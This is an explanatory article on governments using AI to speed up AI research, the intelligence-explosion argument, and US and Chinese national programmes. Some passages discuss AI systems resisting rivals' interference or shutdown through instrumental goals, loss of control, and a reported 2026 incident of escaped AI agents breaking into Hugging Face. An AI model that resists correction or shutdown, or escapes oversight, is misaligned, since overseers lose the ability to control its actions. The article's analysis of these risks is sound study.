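# State-led acceleration of AI research using AI systems, and the risk of rapid self-improvement

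## What does it mean for a state to speed up AI research with AI?

State-led acceleration of AI research means that a government uses AI systems, or directs others to use them, to build better AI systems faster than human researchers could alone. It combines two older ideas. Governments have long run or paid for large technical projects for national purposes, and since at least the 1950s some scientists have thought that a good enough machine could design its own successors. The combination became a practical question in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems began doing most of the coding at the companies that build them.

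A government whose best AI systems are about a year behind a rival's might try to catch up by using those systems to speed up its research. It would put most of its computing power, which could otherwise serve businesses, ministries and the army, into running thousands of copies of its best model. Their only job would be to make the next model better. They would propose changes to the training method, write the code, run small experiments and read the results. The government would then train a new model with whatever worked and give it the same job. If the new model is a better researcher than the old one, the next round should go faster or get further. The government would hope to close the gap after enough rounds. In this debate, the state that is behind is called the laggard and the state ahead of it the frontrunner.

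### The basic terms

AI research and development (R&D) is all the work of making and improving AI systems, including work on their safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four kinds of work: generating and choosing research ideas, designing experiments (which includes most of the coding and data collection), running them, and analysing the results. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do some or all of this work. It ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out the whole process.

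Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), human staff, automated tests and data centres together, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It doesn't have to be a single program rewriting its own code. But a government could have AI write all of its research code and still have no loop, if the new models were no better at research than the ones that wrote the code.

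*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research carried out fully autonomously by AI. It illustrates the possible scale with 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. This is nominally the labour of a million top researchers, though a million researchers would duplicate a good deal of each other's work.

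An intelligence explosion happens when the loop of AI improving AI keeps accelerating and capability rises very far in a short time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it by speed, as an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Others define it by independence from humans. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a definition in which the process, past a certain point, no longer needs human intervention. The difference matters for a state programme because a government could require an official to approve every training run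 and still have an explosion under the first definition, though not under the second.

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some version of this feedback loop already operates, since AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research. An explosion would begin when the loop became strong enough to sustain itself, so that progress would accelerate even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers.

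Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that ASI might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. An intelligence explosion might end in ASI, but the loop could start before AGI. Chan and colleagues think AI may take over AI research before most other jobs because the research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Since September 2026, the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not ASI.

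### Good's argument

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in a paper whose abstract predicts that after the first ultraintelligent machine, such machines will design all the later ones: Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The central passage, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote in full, breaks into five steps:

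1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

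The first three steps are close to true by definition. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth, and "unquestionably" is too strong for it. Even if a machine could design a better one, it doesn't follow that the new one would be much better or that the work would be quick. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow down and level off (later sections take up the mathematics). Even with a finished design, somebody still has to make the chips, power them and wait for the training run to finish.

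Good also begins with a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, which is a more demanding starting point than the one in today's debate. A government could start its loop with systems that are merely good at AI research, as long as it can run a great many of them.

The condition in the fifth step is easy to leave out, and the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before it. Good was already worried about the machines' aims in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that the outcome could be Utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Even so, his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that one would be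 built within the twentieth century. That didn't happen, which doesn't affect the logic of his argument but is a reason for caution about anyone's predicted dates.

### Helping, doing and deciding

"AI is doing AI research" can describe three different situations. Human researchers may still do the research and use an AI system to finish particular steps sooner. AI agents may do the research under human direction, designing the experiments, writing and running the code, and reporting back, while people pick the question and approve the important steps. Or an AI system may set the research agenda, deciding which questions to pursue and how to allocate computing power.

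Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them described roughly this path: tools would first speed up coding, then AI systems would handle sub-tasks under human direction, and eventually systems would run complete research cycles. They disagreed about what would follow.

Different parts of a single project can be at different points on that path. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model of the same name for mathematics and search. Its developers rated AI's autonomy in different parts of their work on a five-level scale. At level 4, AI works independently towards objectives that people have set, and at level 5 it also identifies the objectives. The developers put monitoring of experiments and deployment engineering at level 4, seven other tasks at level 3, and the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at only level 2. In this one self-assessment,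 the most inventive part of the work was the least automated.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between handing over execution, review and decision-making to AI. According to the newest figures, the large US companies have already handed over much of the execution. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging in November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI R&D that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

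That last number is open to interpretation. Pistillo and colleagues' summary takes it to mean that high-level decisions, such as safety assessments, are increasingly passing to AI agents, but they later write that people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The more modest reading seems right, because Chan and colleagues describe the same 26% as work that AI completes under high-level human supervision. That would place the leading companies somewhere between AI helping with research and AI doing it, with early signs of AI deciding. All of these numbers come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the public evidence patchy and almost entirely dependent on voluntary releases.

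A government in a hurry would face constant pressure to hand decisions over to AI, because a process can go no faster than its slowest remaining part allows (Amdahl's law). If human decisions take up a tenth of the time in a research cycle, the cycle could speed up at most tenfold, even if AI made everything else instantaneous. Going faster would require handing over decisions as well. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

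### What goes into AI progress

AI progress depends on roughly four inputs: computing power ("compute"), algorithms (the methods for building and training a model), data, and researchers. AI labour can replace some of these far better than others.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many artificial researchers one company could run. OpenAI's compute for running models can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the daily total by this number gives about 20 million researchers. With a margin of a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ now. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert-level research ability exist and take about as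 much compute to run as current ones. It also assumes that all of this compute goes to research and none to customers.

Researchers produce algorithms, so AI labour that adds to research also adds to algorithmic progress. These improvements feed back quickly because a developer can put a better system to work almost at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two ways this happens. More capable systems can do research tasks that AI could not do before, while more efficient systems get more research out of the same chips on tasks AI can already do. Efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks that still need people.

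AI can generate useful training data more easily in some fields than in others. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, since a computer can check the result within seconds. In biology, checking a result may require a slow and costly experiment. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, so future progress depends a good deal on how much useful data models can generate themselves.

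Compute is the hardest input to increase with AI. AI can help to design chips, and more efficient algorithms make existing chips go further, but new hardware still depends on manufacturing and construction that usually take years. The AI systems that do the research also run on chips, as do their experiments. The laggard in the opening example has used computing power to get more research labour, but it can't use that labour to replace the computing power, at least not soon.

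### What a state adds to a commercial race

Companies are already racing to automate AI research. A state-led project is AI development that a government runs, consolidates, directs or decisively funds for national ends. It differs from a company's project partly because a government that falls behind may conclude that it will soon be unable to defend itself, whereas a company would lose customers. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. Hendrycks and colleagues call the autonomous AI research loop "a powerful lure for states seeking to overtake their rivals", and they think even a non-explosive loop might be enough to outpace a rival.

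A state can also keep its research secret more easily than a company can. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason given for expecting public release was that companies have to show investors growing revenue. A defence ministry has no investors to satisfy, and it can classify the whole programme.

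Then there is compulsion. A company has to buy its chips and persuade people to work for it, while a government can give orders. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an American project that would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to channel AI chips to a compound in the desert. (The same authority could serve caution, by forcing companies to open their research to inspectors.)

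Hendrycks and colleagues describe the project in order to argue against it. Their main objection is that rivals would interfere, meaning they would act to slow or stop it, through anything from export controls to sabotage and military attack. Business competitors poach staff and sue, while states can break into a data centre's networks or bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of interference as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so that ideally no state makes one.

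### The chain of claims

The worry about state-led acceleration rests on a sequence of four claims: states will use AI to speed up AI research, each improvement will make the next one come faster, rivals will interfere, and the AI systems will resist the interference. Each claim can be wrong on its own. People who find the whole story obvious or absurd have often examined only one of them closely.

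States might not use AI to speed up AI research. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but this was only a recommendation. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

The loop may not accelerate. Chan and colleagues find an explosion plausible, based on preliminary and partly mixed evidence, but say productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for one. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. CSET cautions that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, so waiting for certainty may not help much.

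Rivals may not attack the project, either because they don't know about it or because they fear a war more than being behind. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any lead short-lived, which would weaken the case for an attack.

AI systems may not resist interference. The argument that they will relies on instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help with another goal. A system whose task is to improve AI can use its computing power for that task, so it may have a reason to protect it. But a system may also be corrigible, meaning ready to let its legitimate operators correct it or shut it down. Even a corrigible system might still resist foreign saboteurs, because its operators may well want it to. The danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

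The probability that all four claims hold is the product of each claim's probability, assuming the ones before it hold. Someone who gives each claim a 50% chance ends up at about 6% for all four, while someone who gives each 80% ends up at about 41%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how fairly small disagreements at each step can lead to a large disagreement about the final probability.

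A broken link in this chain may not remove the risk, though. A government that thinks its rival's feedback loop is about to take off may attack even if the loop is levelling off. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about unfounded fears of a first strike. Pistillo and colleagues argue that loss of control could also begin with present systems, without rapid self-improvement, as AI agents take on more of the work and people check less of it. By their account of Anthropic's reports, the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50.

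## How might a government do this, and is any doing so now?

To speed up AI research with AI, a government needs a leading model, people who know how to improve it, and a very large number of chips. Private companies have most of these. Published scenarios describe three ways a government could get them: merging private laboratories under state control, centralising the national effort if the country is behind in AI, and setting up a secure government facility. These approaches overlap, since a merged laboratory would also need a secure place to work, but they rest on different assumptions about what the law allows, whether researchers would cooperate, and where the chips would come from.

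### Merging the private laboratories

In *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks such a project is the only sane option. He expects scientists, executives and officials to gradually agree that AGI is close, as physicists once did about the atomic bomb. The government then acts after a shock, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure or helping novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American AI labs. He expects the response to be late and clumsy but enormous, like the response to Covid in March 2020.

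The US government could do this without nationalising any companies. Aschenbrenner's model is the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The large cloud providers, the AI laboratories and the government would form a joint venture. The companies would join more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. They would oversee roughly a hundred million AI systems doing AI research, which he thinks could make a decade's progress in a year.

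Aschenbrenner argues that companies can't do this alone because they couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from copying their models, and because a chief executive shouldn't have sole command of what would be a military weapon. He adds that competing companies would struggle to slow down for safety, whereas a merged project could give up some of its lead to do so. But a merger would only end the race among American companies. Aschenbrenner himself imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, while reading intelligence reports that China is racing ahead.

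He leaves open what would happen if a company refused to join. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might be enough, because it lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the government claimed enough of the country's AI chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. This would effectively ban private projects without any company changing owners. But the Act's power to put government contracts first doesn't cover employment contracts, so the government could use it to redirect chips but not to make researchers stay. And in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, which suggests that an outright takeover would need a new law.

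Persuading the researchers would be the hard part. A merger would ask a few hundred people, many of them rich and some of them foreign citizens, to give up much of their freedom. Aschenbrenner appeals to their sense of duty, which did bring many physicists to Los Alamos, but that was during a world war. In peacetime some researchers would leave, and a few might take what they know abroad. As AI took over more of the research, the project would need fewer people and the problem would shrink.

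The essay *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but private inventors and companies developed it, and the government is still only a customer, often not the largest. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. On this view, nationalising a technology is expensive, and a state can keep its secrets and its technological lead without doing so. The comparison works well if AI becomes militarily useful gradually and in many products, but less well for an intelligence explosion, in which a lead of a few months might decide a conflict and a thief could copy the whole technology as a file. Whether a government would want to take over therefore depends partly on how fast it expects the feedback loop to run.

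Events in 2026 are an early test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* mentions the intrusion). This is close to the kind of shock he had in mind. By October the US government had produced a voluntary agreement and a task force, but no merger. His deadline hasn't passed, though, and he expected the government to move slowly. He points out that in 1941 the American uranium committee for months ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, before the full-scale effort began that December.

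### A catch-up drive

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has the best-known description of how a government that is behind in AI might try to catch up. In mid-2026 of the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader. China's leader distrusts software companies and prefers factories, but decides he can't ignore the race any longer. The government makes the companies share their findings and, over the following year, merges the best researchers into one group under DeepCent. It builds a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with secure housing for the researchers. Almost half of the country's AI computing power goes to the group, and over 80% of new chips go to the site. Chinese intelligence also steals a leading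 American model.

In the scenario, law is barely an obstacle, since the Communist Party can order companies to cooperate. The scenario also assumes that researchers from rival companies will work together productively once ordered to, which is less obvious. Concentrating computing power can make up for some of the shortage, as the scenario assumes, but only once. If a company that had a tenth of the country's chips is given half, it can run five times as many experiments. After that, its computing power can grow only as fast as the country can make, buy or smuggle more chips.

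So far, China has not concentrated its AI research in a single national project. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese work on AGI as a bottom-up movement of companies and scientists working with limited computing power, and explicitly contrasts it with a Manhattan Project. The companies compete with each other and disagree about the best route to AGI. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. The country's leading developers also promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

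*AI 2027* was right that official interest in AGI would grow and that chips would be scarce, but the centralisation it predicted hasn't visibly happened. A secret programme might not show up in this sort of evidence, but it would be hard to take half of a country's AI chips from a thousand competing projects without anyone noticing.

### A secure government facility

Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security, spent 12 months working out how a national project could be set up and secured. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), it warns that this wouldn't be easy and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders can't check that claim, but if it's right, it is a serious problem for any merger of the laboratories, because the spies from all of them would end up in one organization.

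Alternatively, the government could design a site from the start to resist theft and sabotage. Gladstone argues that many existing data centres can't be retrofitted to this standard. The site would need guards and fences, but its builders would also have to know where every component came from, and much of the equipment in a modern data centre comes from China.

This form needs the fewest new laws. The US government already runs secret nuclear weapons laboratories on its own land through contractors, and it can classify what happens there. Staffing is much harder, because security clearances would exclude many of the best AI researchers, a large share of whom were born abroad. This form is also slow. A government that waited until it was convinced that superintelligence was near would begin building when delay mattered most, and companies would meanwhile keep working with increasingly capable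 models in less secure buildings. A facility like this makes sense mainly for a government that starts years early or is willing to hold private projects back until the site is ready.

### What the United States has done

Calls for a national project came before any government programme. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like programme to race to AGI. It asked for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. The programme would therefore mostly have paid private companies to do the work. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, similarly proposed AGI "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project in its *Memorandum for President-Elect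 Trump's Transition Team*. SCSP's chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, later wrote an argument against such a project with Hendrycks and Wang.

The Trump administration framed AI as a race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which it presented as a roadmap to global dominance. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* finds progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, with delivery on infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports still under way. These measures mostly help companies build and sell AI. A state can speed up AI research considerably by making power and land available, without running the research itself.

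The Genesis Mission comes closest to a Manhattan Project in its rhetoric. Trump's November 2025 order launching it compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order's priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

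Genesis is a programme for using AI in science generally, and AI research isn't among its priority fields. The closest overlap is semiconductors, since better chips would eventually give AI developers more computing power. Even so, Genesis is probably the American programme that a president could most easily convert to automating AI research. The government already controls the laboratories, employs scientists with security clearances and owns very large computers, and agents that automate materials research have a lot in common with agents that automate AI research. The government would still need a frontier model and far more AI chips, and it would have to get both from private companies.

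The measures of autumn 2026 are much less ambitious than their names suggest. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) adds that regulators have 60 days to draft a statutory definition, which only Congress could put into law.

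On the same day, leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to a voluntary accord with the White House. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* says the accord covers internal controls, external audits and regular discussions on safety standards. The accord gives the government no control over anyone's research agenda. If the companies keep to it, it is more likely to slow research slightly than to speed it up.

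Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with three vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, or until early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

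According to the reported charter, the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The Force will also consider whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. None of these tasks involves running a research programme. Democratic critics complain that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards, and Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Because it lacks authorisation and money, the Force could not become an AGI project on its own.

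Aschenbrenner expected national security officials to take charge of AI, and Trump has now put his chief intelligence adviser in charge of AI policy. Trump gave the Force the task of keeping America ahead, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The Force is currently a committee, but it could turn out to be an early step towards a state-led project if the February report recommends more than disclosure rules.

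*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026), a chapter of the president's economic report, lists only companies as trying to build AGI: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google.

### What China has done

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, includes a commitment to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous. Qian argues that when it appeared in official use in 2017, readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI. The new plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so it now seems to mean something more ambitious. But "explore" is a modest verb, and AGI isn't in the plan's executive summary.

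China's official targets are mostly about the use of AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The state also funds AI development. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and local governments have paid for centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks and collect training data. Beijing also supports several research institutes that openly work towards AGI. Qian notes that some of them justify this work by creatively interpreting AI Plus, so money for spreading AI can end up supporting AGI research.

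The Shanghai Innovation Institute, one of these state-backed laboratories, has come closest to automating AI research. In September 2025 it described a "self-evolving closed loop", a system that records how AI agents use tools in real tasks and feeds these records back into the model's training. It also claimed that the system had autonomously discovered over 100 new neural network architectures (designs for the structure of a model) in two days. The value of these architectures depends on the models people can build with them, and new architectures often do well in small tests but bring little benefit at full scale. Still, the institute was automating the inventive part of AI research, which the developers of ZGCM-1 rated as their least automated work.

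Leaders of Chinese companies now talk openly about self-improvement. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told officials and investors in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that there was already a practical path to it. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) relays two more examples from the autumn. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In February, MiniMax claimed that AI was already generating 80% of its newly committed code.

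Many Chinese researchers, however, have a different loop in mind from the American one. As Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, describes it, developers first build a model that can handle language and images and understand the physical world, and then give it a body. The model predicts what its actions will do, acts, observes what happens and learns from the result. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, thinks this contact with the world would let AI go beyond the human knowledge in its training data, and eventually build its own training infrastructure and upgrade its own architecture.

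A loop that runs through robots would be slower than one that runs through code. A program can run thousands of times in parallel within minutes, but a robot has to pick up a cup in real time, and every extra robot costs money. Qian suggests that the theory is partly a response to China's circumstances, since it relies more on China's factories and robots and less on the chips it lacks. That's a reason to be a little suspicious of the theory, though it doesn't make it wrong. She says the same of American theories, which favour a country with plenty of chips.

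The Chinese government's warnings about self-improving AI have also become more specific. Its AI safety framework of September 2024 mentioned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. According to NDTV, the 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Thorbecke reports that the government has since warned of a self-accelerating trend.

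On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article about what might happen in an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs, it warns that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst", the article may express only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Still, it is strong evidence that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the Party.

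### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Many specialists on China have thought that its government wants AI mainly as an economic tool and is content to spread cheap, good-enough systems through the country's factories, hospitals and offices. Americans who argue for a national project usually assume instead that China is running one or soon will be.

There is strong evidence that China's top leaders are pursuing an economic strategy for AI. The most concrete national targets are for adoption. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI development strategy, thinks that getting AI to everyone matters more for China than chasing AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, also emphasises practical problems. China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce give policymakers an obvious use for robots. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* suggests that Chinese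 officials see AI as powerful but governable through standards, security assessments and testing.

The popularity of open-weight models also fits this view. A state that hoped to dominate the world through its lead in AI would be unlikely to let its best companies give their models away. This evidence is limited, because open release also helps a company that is behind attract users, and the company can stop whenever it likes.

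The best evidence that China has larger ambitions comes from people below the top leadership, some of whom it listens to. Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session that Xi Jinping chaired. The new Five-Year Plan's wording closely follows earlier descriptions of the path to AGI by Chinese AI scientists. Wu Yongming has gone further than most, telling a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and ASI was the ultimate goal. Company leaders like Wu have commercial reasons to talk this way, as they do in the United States.

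In September 2026, Chinese state media angrily dismissed American AI executives' calls for a slowdown as a plan to preserve US dominance, and *Global Times* described Anthropic's as a "Cold War playbook". This is weaker evidence of a secret race to ASI than it looks, because a government that only wanted cheap AI for its factories and suspected its rival of trying to hold it back would say the same. The *Qiushi* article is also ambiguous. People who believe that an intelligence explosion could kill everyone have a reason not to start one, but because they also believe one is possible, some may conclude that China should start one first.

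Qian concludes that Beijing is curious about AGI but not convinced of its overriding importance. She also gives a good reason not to rely on official language. Neither the Shanghai Innovation Institute nor MiniMax described its work as recursive self-improvement, although both were attempting it by most technical definitions. Automating coding is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so it can build much of the self-improvement loop for ordinary commercial reasons. An analyst who searches speeches for "superintelligence" will miss this work, and may also mistake an optimistic chief executive's views for the state's.

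jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies have come to take AGI seriously but not ASI. Wu is an exception, but the distinction between AGI and ASI is helpful. There is decent evidence that important people in China want human-level AI, and good evidence that Chinese companies are automating their own research. The evidence that the Chinese state is racing to ASI is thin. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar judgement, and the *Qiushi* article doesn't overturn it.

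This could change quickly. Judging by the three scenarios, if Beijing did start to race, it would probably move chips from many companies to one or two, restrict what leading researchers can publish or where they can travel, and stop the best laboratories from releasing their weights. Each of these steps would hinder a government that mainly wanted to spread AI through the economy, so they would be much better evidence of a race than the wording of an official plan.

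### Which programmes count

A programme counts as state-led acceleration only if a state leads it and AI does at least part of the AI research. Most of the programmes above meet only one of these conditions.

| Programme | Is it state-led? | Does it automate AI research? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis Mission | Yes | Not as its aim; it automates research in other sciences |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No; the companies joined voluntarily and run their own research | No; it concerns safety controls and audits |
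| Super Intelligence Force | Yes | No; it writes policy recommendations |
| China's Five-Year Plan and AI Plus | Yes | No; they encourage AI development and use in general |
| Shanghai Innovation Institute | At least partly; it has state backing | In part, by its own account |
| Leading US companies | No | Yes, for a growing share of the work |
| Leading Chinese companies | No, though the state encourages them | Yes, at least for coding |

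Only the Shanghai Innovation Institute has a reasonable claim to pass both. Even there, state backing doesn't necessarily mean that the state directs the work, and one institute with an experimental system is far from a national effort to overtake the United States. There is no public sign of a large programme of this kind in either country, though a classified one could exist.

Nobody publishes a figure for how much of this research private companies do. In the United States, companies own the leading models and do nearly all of the known research to improve them. State-backed institutes have a larger role in China, but companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot build the best-known models there.

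Private ownership of AI is less of a safeguard than it might seem, because a government that wanted to automate AI research today could use the models, agents and data centres that companies already run. It might need only contracts and priority orders, so a programme could be running within months of a decision instead of years. In 1941, by contrast, the US government had to create an industry before it could build an atomic bomb.

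## When would AI research done by AI keep accelerating?

If a government used its country's models and data centres for AI research, better AI would do more research, but the remaining improvements would be harder to find. Progress would keep accelerating only if the research gained from each improvement outweighed the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

### A simple model of the loop

The simplest version leaves out human researchers and new hardware. A fixed stock of chips runs AI researchers, whose only product is more efficient software. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI labour those chips can supply, and let R be all the research done so far. In suitable units, the model assumes that

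S = R<sup>r</sup>

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 1, doubling cumulative research doubles efficiency. If r is 0.8, it raises efficiency by only about 74%, and if r is 1.2, by about 130%.

Because AI does all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to S. The length of each doubling follows in four steps:

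1. To double S, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>.
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new research as the one before.
3. The chips now supply twice as much AI labour, so research goes twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

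| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, so even the loop that slows down eventually produces large gains. The three cases are also hard to tell apart early on. The first two doublings together take about 13, 12 or 11 months, and the noise in real measurements of AI progress is much larger than those differences.

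When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant ratio, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. With r at 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after about four years and seven months. This is an artefact of the model, since by the fortieth doubling efficiency would be doubling every two days, which leaves no time to train anything. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes efficiency would become infinite. He treats the infinity as physicists often treat those in their equations, as a sign that something left out of the model must take over before then.

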